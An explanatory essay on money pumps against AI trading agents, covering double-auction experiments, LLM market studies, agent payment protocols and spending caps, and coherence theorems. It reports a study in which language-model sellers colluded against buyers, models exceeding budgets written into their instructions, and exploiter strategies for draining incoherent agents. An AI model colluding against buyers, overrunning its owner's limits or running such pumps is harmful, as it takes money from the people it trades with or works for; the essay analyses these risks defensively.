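Total demand can be sensible even when an individual agent's choices are not. One of the thousand agents may buy one unit at $2 and four at $3. Becker wrote that households may be irrational while markets are "quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading this as a claim about efficiency. The phrase means only that total demand falls when the price rises. An exploiter trades with individual agents, so sensible total demand doesn't protect them.

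*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts a dispute in which the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's consumers all take prices as given. Somebody has to set the prices, and that person can't be choosing at random from a fixed menu. In a money pump, the exploiter sets the prices and can set different ones for each agent.

### Where random traders fail

Random traders reach the competitive price, where supply equals demand, only in favourable conditions. Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can be far from the competitive price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Cliff (2008) traces the original result to symmetry in *Market-Based Systems*. Random bids and asks tend to meet in the middle of their range, which is the competitive price in a symmetric market.

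Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $2 and five buyers each have a value of $10. Sellers outnumber buyers, so competition would push the price down to $2. In the simplified auction above, with either side equally likely to have quoted first, random traders trade at $6 on average, which is $4 more than buyers would pay under competition. Efficiency is still 100%, because every trade creates a gain of $8. In a full auction, the lowest of many asks would bring the price down, though not all the way to $2.

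Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the prices don't settle in any useful sense even in the original market. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past quotes to estimate which offers others would accept. So steady prices seem to need a little learning.

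*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) explains why random prices appear to settle. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and leave, so the range of possible prices narrows for the remaining traders. In the paper's example, if traders leave in exactly that order, the first trade can happen at any price from 30 to 140, but the last only between 55 and 65.

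One experiment tested whether random traders reach the competitive price because the range of possible prices narrows as trades use up opportunities to buy and sell. It replaced each used opportunity with an identical one for another trader, so the range never narrowed. Human traders still reached the competitive price, but random traders didn't. A market for AI agents that runs day and night, with new orders always arriving, would resemble this experiment more than a market where opportunities run out.

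### Language models in the same auction

Language models have also done worse than people in double auctions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* used language models to repeat an experiment on people that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with one unit to trade per round and a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. At the competitive price of $2, six pairs would trade. Each model played all 22 traders in ten separate runs of five rounds.

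| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Price spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| People (Smith's experiment) | Not given | Not given | 3.5% |

The price spread is the typical distance between trade prices and $2, as a percentage of $2. The smallest model did best, though the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of size. Both larger models ended with much lower efficiency than the 99% that random traders achieved in Sunder's market. That comparison is rough because the markets had different traders and time limits.

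GPT-5.4's agents lost most of these gains because they improved on the best offer by only one cent at a time and often ran out of turns before anyone agreed. A longer round might have produced more trades. The agents' caution about price could even help against an exploiter who needs them to accept quickly.

The exploiter would also benefit from how GPT-5.4's agents opened. When the other side had made the first offer, nearly all of them opened at their own private limit and so gave up their whole gain. Suppose a seller opens by asking for $4, and a buyer responds by bidding their limit of $3.25. Any seller can now take that bid, although the competitive price is $2. Everyone in the market also learns what the buyer would pay. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed this pattern, so an exploiter couldn't rely on it with every model.

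Models that sell may also cooperate against buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, through 30 rounds of trading. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages in ordinary language. Mixing GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the sellers didn't always reduce collusion. If exploiters colluded in the same way, they could keep the price of a swap at 50 cents instead of undercutting one another down to 10.

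*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* points out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because models that don't collude may also fail to settle at the competitive price. The difference in collusion between the versions with and without messages is better evidence, since such a failure would affect both.

### Why efficiency doesn't rule out a money pump

A zero-intelligence trader can't be money-pumped because it has one fixed value for each good. Suppose the experiment had three goods, and a trader valued A at $3, B at $4 and C at $5. Under the no-loss rule, it would pay at most $1 to swap A for B or B for C, and it would have to receive at least $2 to swap C for A. It therefore couldn't lose money by trading from A to B to C and back to A.

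An agent that pays 50 cents for each of the three swaps that lead from A back to A can't have a consistent dollar value for each item, because A would have to be worth at least $1.50 more than itself. A rule against trading below one's own value therefore can't be applied to this agent. A rule that forbids only swaps the agent itself considers a loss would allow all three.

An exchange couldn't enforce the no-loss rule, because it can check that a buyer who bids $10 has $10, but not that the good is worth $10 to the buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat show that the rule is a restriction on the traders' behaviour, not a budget constraint that the market imposes, as Gode and Sunder described it. So the programmers made the random traders coherent in the one respect that matters for a money pump.

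The experiments also forbade resale, so a trader couldn't have traded around a preference cycle. *Minimal Intelligence Agents in Double Auction Markets with Speculators* adds speculators and finds that efficiency falls as their number grows. Its traders don't have preference cycles either.

A market can be perfectly efficient while one trader steadily loses to another, because efficiency measures the total gain regardless of who receives it. Suppose a buyer values a good at $10 and the seller's cost is $2. Whether the price is $6 or $9.90, the trade creates a gain of $8 and efficiency is 100%. But if the buyer makes the trade 100 times, it pays $390 more at the higher price.

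A money pump hardly affects efficiency either. Suppose the traders in a market gain $1,200 a day, the most they can, and an exploiter runs one agent through 100 cycles of three swaps, collecting $150 and spending a cent on each swap. The goods end up where they began and the $150 only changes hands, so the market's total gain falls by just the $3 spent on swaps. Efficiency drops from 100% to 99.75%, which a market operator could easily miss.

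Real traders shifted gains in this way in a 2001 trial at IBM, where people traded against software in a continuous double auction. Cliff reports average scores of 1.030 and 1.023 for two kinds of software and 0.876 for the people. A score above 1 means a trader earned more than they would have at the competitive price. The software did well partly at the people's expense, though people could lose without having a preference cycle.

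Random traders would lose to better ones too. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and found strategies that do better in markets full of zero-intelligence traders. A market can therefore work well as a whole while giving its cleverer members a reason to exploit the others.

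### What each kind of market denies an exploiter

Market rules can protect an incoherent agent by stopping an exploiter from choosing a price for that agent alone. If the agent with the 50-cent premiums trades computing blocks that each have a competitive price of $40, and pays 0.2 cents in fees per swap, its losses depend heavily on how it trades.

| Form of trade | What an exploiter can't do | Cost of a lap to the agent |
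|---|---|---|
| One posted price for each good, for buying and selling | Charge this agent more than others | 0.6 cents |
| Batch auction with many traders | Charge this agent more, or profit from speed | 0.6 cents |
| Continuous double auction with bids at $39.80 and asks at $40.20 | Hide better offers from the agent | $1.20 plus fees |
| Private one-to-one bargaining | Very little | $1.50 plus fees |

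Posted prices protect the agent only if they apply to goods and not to swaps. A seller could post a 50-cent charge for each swap, as a subscription provider might for each change of plan. Every customer would see the same charges, and the agent would still lose $1.50 on each cycle of three swaps.

Prices must also stay the same during the cycle of trades, or at least not move in a way the exploiter controls. A seller who raises each price just before the agent buys and lowers it just before the agent sells isn't offering a uniform price. Online sellers can show each visitor a different price, so an agent needs some way to check what others pay.

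**Batch auctions** collect orders for a set time and then settle them together. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, honest bids of $10, $8 and $3 would meet asks of $2, $4 and $9. The exchange could settle both worthwhile trades at $6, whereas the first price in a continuous auction among random traders could be anything from $2 to $10. Sunder notes that batching can raise efficiency because a buyer with a low value can't get the good just by bidding first. But prices take longer to respond to news.

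In a batch auction, an exploiter gains nothing by arriving first, so an agent's habit of taking the first proposal does less harm. The wait between batches also limits how fast a money pump can run. If the exchange settles orders once an hour and the agent makes one swap per batch, it can complete a three-swap cycle at most eight times a day.

This protection depends on having enough traders. If the exploiter is the only seller of B, it can ask for $40.50, and the agent will pay because that price is within its limit. If the exploiter is also the only seller of C and then of A, the lap costs $1.50 again. Eight laps a day would then cost the agent $12, even though the auction charges everyone the same price.

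A continuous double auction protects the agent less than a batch auction does, because the agent has to sell at the bid and buy at the ask. In a busy market the gap might be a cent, so a lap of three swaps would cost 3 cents plus fees. The agent can still see the best offers, and a rival can undercut an expensive one, so the exploiter can't charge 50 cents a swap while a cheaper route is available.

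**One-to-one bargaining** lets the exploiter choose the goods, their order, the wording and the price. It can also try a different price on the next copy of the same model without anyone noticing. Private bargaining has worked badly for people too. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a experiment published by the economist Edward Chamberlin in 1948, in which buyers and sellers met at random and negotiated. Prices were volatile, and the traders obtained only a fraction of the possible gains. When Smith made all bids, asks and trades public in his own experiment, prices quickly approached the competitive level.

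Incoherent agents are therefore most exposed to money pumps when they negotiate privately over standard goods that have no public price, such as computing reservations with slightly different terms. Private bargaining over unique goods is less suited to pumps, though the agent can still get a bad deal.

Moving standard goods to batch auctions would remove much of the danger of money pumps without making any agent more coherent. But an exploiter can still offer an agent a private deal outside the auction, so the auction's rules protect the agent only if its owner stops it from accepting such deals.

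## How far do spending limits and approval rules bound the losses?

An owner can limit what an agent loses without correcting its preferences. Payment systems in late 2026 let owners cap the size of each purchase, choose which sellers an agent may pay and, in some cases, cap its total spending. Limits on single purchases don't stop a money pump that takes 50 cents a swap, because every payment is small. A cap on total losses stops it, as does a rule against buying back what the agent has sold, but both also block some useful trades.

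### From the user's limits to the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets an agent prove that its user authorized a purchase. The proof is a mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms. The first version had an intent mandate and a cart mandate, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates the latest release, version 0.2, to April 2026. That version has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money.

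AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out these steps for a purchase that an agent makes while its user is away:

1. The user signs two "open" mandates, which set limits but don't name a final purchase. The open Checkout Mandate lists acceptable goods and merchants. The open Payment Mandate limits the money, for instance by setting the largest payment allowed. The user reads both on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model, and confirms with something like a fingerprint.
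2. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant signs a statement of the exact goods and price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that purchase. Each contains a code computed from the merchant's statement, so a later change to the price would show.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate against the user's limits. The card network may check it too. If the payment passes, the wallet company releases a payment token.
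5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

In the documentation's example, the user allows one pair of shoes from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent buys the shoes for $199. A user who is present approves the final purchase directly.

The payment network records who receives the money, how much, from which card or account, and the code that stands for the purchase, but not what was bought. This protects the user's privacy but also hides a money pump. During a lap, the network records three 50-cent payments, and each merchant sees one swap. Only someone with all three receipts, usually the owner or the company that runs the agent, can tell that the agent has A again.

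A merchant that doubts a purchase can ask the agent's owner to come back and confirm it, but a merchant running a money pump has no reason to. The owner therefore has to rely on the wallet company and the network. AP2 allows one company to fill several of these roles, so the owner is safer with a wallet company that is independent of the sellers.

### How Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI limit agents

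The other large payment systems offer similar limits on single purchases.

| System | Limits on the agent | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Goods, merchants, size and number of payments, total budget | Merchant, wallet company and sometimes the network |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Amount and end time for each instruction, spending limits, types of merchant, real-time approval | Visa |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Range of amounts, goods, merchants | Any party that receives the evidence |
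| OpenAI's commerce protocol | One purchase, one merchant, maximum amount, expiry | The merchant's payment provider |

Visa registers agents and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. In Bank of America's developer documentation, each instruction to an agent has an amount above which the payment should fail and a time when the permission expires. Users can also restrict merchant types and require real-time approval for some payments, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform, letting AI agents swipe your card*. VentureBeat's *Visa just made it possible for AI to spend your money* describes a matching process that can hold up a payment before it completes.

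Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a workflow in which the agent shows the customer a list of options and pays only after the customer picks one. Customers don't have this protection when their agents trade without asking them.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what a user authorized. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, says AP2 defines how companies communicate the user's permission, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of it. Google and Mastercard have given both to the alliance to develop as standards. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, software can enforce the numerical limits, but descriptive fields only provide context. Writing "don't make pointless swaps" in a description would not automatically protect the owner.

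ChatGPT purchases use the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a payment provider issues a single-use token with a maximum amount for a purchase the user has approved. The example in the protocol's *Delegate payment* ties a token worth up to $100 to one merchant and one checkout. A lap of the money pump would need three tokens and three approvals. The maximum on each token wouldn't matter, since the exploiter wants only 50 cents, and the token doesn't track what the user has spent with earlier ones.

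### Limits outside the model

An owner can also write a limit into the agent's instructions, but that limit works only if the model obeys it. In negotiation tests by Zhu and colleagues, summarized by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 broke their budgets in more than 10% of cases. One agent had $500 for a phone and agreed to pay $900. Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget but exceeded a low one 20.2% of the time. These are old models, and newer ones may obey more reliably, but an owner who wants a guarantee still needs a limit that the model can't override.

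AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent other parties from manipulating a language model with hidden instructions. They therefore treat the agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary, predictable code to check every mandate. These checks stop the agent from exceeding its spending limit, though it may still make bad choices within that limit.

Spending limits and approval rules cover only payments that go through the system that enforces them. AP2's mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Visa's spending rules for business cards apply only to payments over its network. An agent with a card and a stablecoin wallet could stay within its card limit and still lose money through x402. Google has published an example that combines AP2 with x402, but a simpler defence is to keep little money in the wallet,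 because the agent can't lose more from it than it holds.

In a survey of agent commerce also titled *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that current payment protocols still leave gaps in authorization and that owners need several layers of defence. They found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026. Many agents therefore probably trade without mandates.

### Four rules against a 50-cent pump

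Suppose the owner of the agent with the computing blocks tries four rules, one at a time. The exploiter swaps the blocks directly, so only the 50-cent premiums pass through the payment system.

| Rule | What happens to the pump | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase above $50 | Every swap goes through | Everything in its account |
| The owner approves payments above $25 | Every swap goes through | Everything in its account |
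| Total net spending can't exceed $5 | Stops after ten swaps | $5 |
| No buying back what the agent has sold | Stops before the third swap | $1 |

The per-purchase limit fails because the exploiter can make as many small trades as it likes. AP2 also lets an owner set a minimum payment, and a $1 minimum would block the 50-cent premiums. But the exploiter could instead buy A from the agent for $40 and sell it B for $40.50, which is well above the minimum.

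An approval threshold fails for the same reason unless the owner sets it very low. If the threshold is zero, the owner has to approve every purchase. For an agent that makes 200 small purchases a day, at ten seconds each, the owner would spend 33 minutes a day checking them. People who get that many requests are likely to start approving them without reading. Even a careful owner could approve all three swaps, since B may look like a reasonable replacement for A when the owner sees only that swap.

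Approvals work better when they depend on a running total. The software could ask for approval only after the agent has spent $5 on swaps since the last approval, and then show what the agent held at the start, what it holds now and how much it has paid. The owner then gets one request instead of ten and can easily spot the pump.

### What a $5 cap does to the exploiter

A $5 cap allows ten swaps, which is three full laps and the first swap of a fourth. In the break-even model, trades cost the exploiter 1 cent each and the agent goes on to another lap with probability 0.9. It therefore reaches the second lap with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81 and the fourth with probability 0.729. The exploiter's expected take is

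(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × $1.47 + 0.729 × $0.49 ≈ $4.34

Without the cap, the exploiter gained $14.70 per agent. The cap raises the number of identical agents it needs to recover the $19 it spent finding the cycle from two to five. The same calculation works for other caps.

| Cap | Expected take per agent | Agents needed to recover $19 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.47 | 13 |
| $5 | $4.34 | 5 |
| $10 | $7.41 | 3 |
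| $20 | $11.09 | 2 |
| None | $14.70 | 2 |

A spending cap protects each owner better than it deters an exploiter, who can move on to other agents with the same cyclic preferences. If thousands of agents run the same model, finding five victims is hardly more difficult than finding two. A cap deters exploiters mainly when few agents share those preferences, or when it is so low that an exploiter can barely complete one cycle of trades with each agent.

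These figures also depend on the owner investigating when the agent reaches the cap. If the cap resets the next day and the pump continues where it stopped, the exploiter still expects to collect $14.70, but more slowly. If the agent also starts each day with no memory of earlier trades, the exploiter can expect another $4.34 every day, enough to recover the cost of the search from a single agent in five days.

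### Why a cap is hard to set

A cap on all spending must be high enough to cover the purchases the owner wants. AP2's budget is one such cap, and it counts every payment under a mandate without subtracting refunds or money the agent earns from sales. An agent that buys $1,000 of computing a month needs a budget of at least $1,000, which is enough for 2,000 swaps at 50 cents each.

The same budget is much stricter if the exploiter uses ordinary sales and purchases. Each swap then includes a $40.50 purchase, and the $1,000 runs out after 24 swaps. The agent has lost only $12 by then, because it received $40 for each block it sold. The budget's protection therefore depends on how the exploiter settles its trades, and an exploiter would choose direct swaps.

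A loss cap avoids this problem by separating useful purchases from losses. The owner's software can calculate

Loss = money paid − money received + value of starting goods − value of current goods − value of goods used as planned

An agent that buys $10 of data at the public price and uses it has lost nothing by this measure. After one cycle of the money pump, the agent holds A again, so the value of A cancels out and the loss is the $1.50 in premiums. The software should value the agent's holdings at the same prices at the start and the end. Otherwise, a drop in the market price of a block from $40 to $34 would trigger a $5 loss cap even though nobody had exploited the agent.

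Partway through a cycle of trades, the software needs prices to measure losses, and prices are hardest to find for the goods best suited to a money pump, such as subscriptions. The owner could wait to check losses until the agent gets back something it held before, or set a small separate budget for swaps. For example, an agent might have $1,000 a month to buy computing from approved sellers and $5 for exchanging blocks of computing it already has.

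Small caps add up over time and across agents. A cap of $5 a day allows $1,825 of losses in a year, whereas $5 a month allows $60. A company with 200 agents and a daily cap of $5 on each could lose $1,000 a day while every agent stayed within its limit. The company needs a second cap on all of them together, and a way to notice when many agents reach their limits in the same week. Mandates add up too, so ten open mandates with $5 budgets allow $50 in total. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to see and manage their active mandates, and that mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

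AP2 can also limit how often an agent pays. An open mandate normally covers one purchase, which would end the pump after the first swap. For repeated payments, the owner can set an interval and a maximum number of payments. A mandate for one payment a month and 12 in total would cap the agent's losses at $6 in premiums over a year, but it would be useless to an agent that buys computing by the minute.

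### Rules against buying back

The buy-back rule is the only one of the four that targets the defining feature of a money pump, the agent's return to something it has already traded away. The agent swaps A for B and B for C, and then the software refuses the swap back to A. By then the exploiter has collected $1.00 from the agent and spent 2 cents, so it needs 20 agents to recover the $19. The rule works even if each offer comes from a different seller or a new false identity, because it depends only on what the agent has held.

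It does less against an agent with a position bias, which may pay for almost any similar good that an exploiter lists in the right place. With a catalogue of 20 such goods, the exploiter could lead the agent through 19 swaps without offering anything twice, and collect about $9.50. If sellers keep adding new goods, the losses have no fixed limit.

The software also needs a rule for when two goods count as the same. An exploiter could replace a block of computing time that starts at 9:00 with one that starts at 9:05. If the software treats the two as different goods, the pump can continue. If it treats all similar blocks as one good, it will also stop the agent from replacing a block that no longer fits the schedule.

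Honest traders also buy things back, for instance when their workload grows. A 24-hour ban would let them do so once it expired, but it would also let the exploiter run about one lap a day and take $1.50 each time. A better exception would let the agent buy the good back if it pays no more than it received, or if its user confirms that the need has changed.

AP2 has no buy-back rule, but it lets developers define new limits. Any company that checks a mandate must reject a limit it doesn't recognize, so an agent with a new rule could trade only with companies that had adopted it. Those companies would also need to know what the agent sold elsewhere. A list of everything the agent may buy in total, such as one B and one C, would have much the same effect, but version 0.2 can't spread such a list over several purchases. For now, it is most practical to put the rule in the owner's software.

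### Refunds, cancellations and liability

Refunds can reduce a loss if someone notices it and the payment system allows complaints. Under OpenAI's commerce protocol, the merchant and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds and disputes. That is normal when the merchant is honest, but in a money pump the agent's owner would be asking the exploiter for a refund.

Card disputes are a greater threat to the exploiter, especially when owners set caps. At Stripe's card rate, the exploiter expects to earn about $1.64 from an agent with a $5 cap, so the $15 fee for one dispute would exceed its expected earnings from nine agents. A signed mandate doesn't add a dispute process to stablecoin payments.

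Mandates may even make a dispute over a money pump harder to win. AP2's signed mandates record what the owner allowed, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. That helps an owner whose agent paid for the wrong goods or exceeded its limit. In a pump, though, they would show three swaps within the limits, each for the goods described. The owner's best evidence is the records of all three swaps together, but disputes usually concern one payment at a time.

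A right to cancel has a similar weakness. European Union law generally gives consumers, but not companies, 14 days to cancel an online purchase, and the United States has no general equivalent. An owner who could cancel would have to undo the swaps in reverse order, because the agent no longer has the B it got in the first swap. The agent would return A for C and 50 cents, then C for B and 50 cents, then B for A and 50 cents. If the three swaps were with different sellers and one of them refused, the owner would recover only part of the money.

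It is also unclear who should bear a loss that nobody can reverse. AP2's documentation names the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the companies that process the payment as candidates. The protocol supplies evidence for deciding among them but doesn't assign the loss. Visa's passkeys, which confirm a user's identity on a device, can make a payment eligible for a "liability shift". In card payments, this usually moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the bank that issued the card. The shift wouldn't obviously cover a money pump, in which the user authorized the agent and the seller delivered what it promised.

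The owner will therefore probably bear the loss unless a contract makes the agent's supplier cover it. An owner who loses $1.50 may not think it worth investigating. A supplier that had to compensate the owners of 100,000 copies for the same lap would pay $150,000, so it would have good reason to look for the cycle before an exploiter found it.

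## Would trading losses make AI systems more coherent?

Trading losses put only weak pressure on AI systems to become coherent, because an owner can usually stop a loss for less than it costs to change the model. The pressure would be stronger if contracts made suppliers pay for their customers' losses, because a supplier would then want to correct a preference cycle in its model. Developers who want coherent models can also train for coherence directly, before anyone has lost money.

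### From a loss to a better model

The last premise of the argument from agent commerce is that losses select for coherence. A loss does this only if an inconsistency caused it, someone notices it and traces it to that inconsistency, and the owner or developer changes or replaces the model. To make AI systems more coherent in general, the change must also affect choices outside trading. If noticing the loss, tracing it, changing the model and affecting other choices each happened half the time, only one in 16 losses caused by an inconsistency would have this broader effect.

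In the marketplace experiments, agents lost money through faults such as gullibility and weak bargaining, not through preference cycles. An owner who learns from such losses will look for an agent that is harder to fool, and that agent may still have cyclic preferences.

Owners may not notice their losses. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. A money pump is easier to spot if someone checks the accounts, since they show the same goods and less money. A company could also compare the results of agents that run on different models. Suppose monthly results vary with a standard deviation of $50, and one model loses $5 a month more than another. The company would need about 1,600 agents on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform could make this comparison, but a household has too few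 agents.

It can also be hard to tell whether an inconsistency caused the loss. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back. The airline could claim to have run a money pump, but the traveller wanted the trip. An agent that swapped computing blocks from A to B to C and back to A may likewise have been following its user's changing workload. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, because the function could rate that exact history above all others. The records alone therefore can't prove that the agent was inconsistent, and an investigator also needs to know what the user wanted at the time.

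With that information, the investigator can give the model the same description of the user's needs and ask about each of the three pairs again, ten times in each order. At 1 cent a question, this test costs 60 cents.

### Why owners may leave the model alone

An owner who has found the inconsistency still has little reason to correct it. Many owners rent a closed model that they can't retrain. They can instead cap the agent's losses, block unknown sellers or have the payment software refuse swaps, which does little harm if the agent only needs to buy.

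These measures also make it less worthwhile to correct the model later. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each lose $5 a month to money pumps, or $12,000 a year in total. Retraining the model for $10,000 would pay for itself within a year. But if the company first spends a day writing a rule against buying back sold goods, and the rule prevents 90% of the losses, only $1,200 a year in losses remains, and retraining would take more than eight years to pay for itself.

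Restricting trade can be reasonable as well as inexpensive. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank market structures when traders hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable. The paper is about financial markets, but an owner has a similar reason to cap an agent's spending, since a trader with mistaken beliefs can be better off with fewer chances to act on them.

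Owners often replace models, mainly to get more capable ones. Because coherence tends to rise with model size, agents may become more coherent even if nobody responds to trading losses. The strength of that trend is in dispute. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, cites stress tests that found substantial incoherence in models' values.

### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

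Suppose owners did correct every inconsistency that cost them money. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent that never wastes resources in this way must act as if it had a utility function. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy does strictly better. For example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades.

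Yudkowsky extends the argument to gambles, using a version of a well-known experiment. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If *u* is the utility of each prize and winning nothing has a utility of zero, these preferences require

*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m) and 0.5 × *u*($1m) < 0.45 × *u*($5m)

Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives *u*($1m) < 0.9 × *u*($5m), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences.

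An exploiter can profit from this contradiction by offering a switch between the two prizes, initially set to the certain $1 million. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play. Before the toss, the agent prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so it pays a penny to change the switch. If it gets to play, it then prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to change the switch back.

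Yudkowsky says many theorems point to the same conclusion. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives their general form, which is that an agent must be using a dominated strategy if its behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ranking of outcomes. But in a footnote to his essay, Yudkowsky describes his own examples as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. The representation theorem usually cited links four axioms to expected utility and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. Yudkowsky points to the complete class theorem as the real argument. It shows that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

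Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments exist for each axiom, but he objects that they rely on assumptions about how an agent will choose, which a capable agent may not satisfy. The weak point is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

Thornley doesn't deny that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money. But if he is right, trading losses could remove every exploitable cycle without producing an agent that maximizes expected utility.

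### A rule for agents that can't compare everything

An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from money pumps by never choosing an option that ranks below one it has already turned down.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two blocks of computing time will choose whichever one comes with an extra dollar, but an agent that can't compare them may still have no preference even with the extra dollar.

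Suppose a user cares about speed and privacy but has never said how much of one to give up for the other. Block A is fast, and block B is slower but keeps the user's data private. The user's agent has no preference between them, even if one costs $1 more. It holds A and accepts a free swap for B. A seller then offers to trade A back to it for B plus $1. The agent might accept, which would leave it with A and $1 less than it started with.

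The rule prevents this. When the agent swapped A for B, it turned down the chance to keep A for free. Paying $1 to get A back is worse than that, so the agent refuses and keeps B. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred paying $1 for A to keeping B.

The agent still can't be an expected-utility maximizer. If having no preference meant equal utility, A would have the same utility as B, and B would have the same utility as A with the dollar fee. A would then have the same utility with or without the fee, but the agent prefers to keep its dollar.

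Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason back from the last one. Transitive means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The agent needs less foresight if it can always refuse a swap. Suppose it hasn't turned down anything it prefers to its current good. If it swaps for a good it prefers, it won't have turned down anything better than the new good either, because by transitivity it would have preferred that option to the old good too. The agent can therefore accept every swap it wants and still follow the rule.

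An agent with a preference cycle has more trouble following the rule. After it swaps A for B, it wants to swap B for C, but it has to refuse because it prefers A to C and has already turned down A. Refusing stops the pump after one 50-cent payment.

The agent's software also needs to keep a record of rejected options between sessions and be able to clear it when the user's needs change. The owner can then leave the agent's preferences incomplete. That may be better for the user than a complete ranking, which would make the agent decide how much privacy a faster block is worth.

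### When markets take money from bad traders

Markets can also select among agents without anyone noticing or diagnosing a loss. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, although nobody planned the route. Agents with preference cycles might similarly run out of money, leaving the market to agents without such cycles.

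In Alchian's argument, survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, and some are lucky. They aren't necessarily good traders, and an agent's long record of profit could be luck. Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and in each of them one player has been ahead since the first toss.

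Later economists worked out when wealth flows to traders with accurate beliefs. In a simple version, each agent divides all its money among bets on the possible outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, and the prices adjust until every bet has a buyer. When outcome *s* occurs, the ratio of two agents' wealth changes as follows:

New ratio = old ratio × *p*₁(*s*)/*p*₂(*s*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two agents gave to that outcome. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and one agent says 60% while the other says 50%. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

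0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per bet, so the accurate agent typically gains about 2% on the other each time. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate agent holds 99% of the money after about 230 bets.

Selection against small errors takes much longer. Against an agent that estimates 58%, the accurate agent needs about 5,600 bets to reach 99%. That would take about four days at one bet a minute but 15 years at one a day, and developers would have replaced both models long before 15 years had passed. Cheap and frequent trading could therefore make this kind of selection much faster.

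The general result holds in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible future outcome. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied a market with some accurate forecasters. According to a review by Blume and Easley (2007), *Market Competition and Selection*, he proved that among equally patient traders, only those with accurate expectations survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of complete markets. They also found that, other things being equal, these markets favour traders who learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, provided the truth is among the possibilities they consider. In another paper, Blume and Easley showed that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

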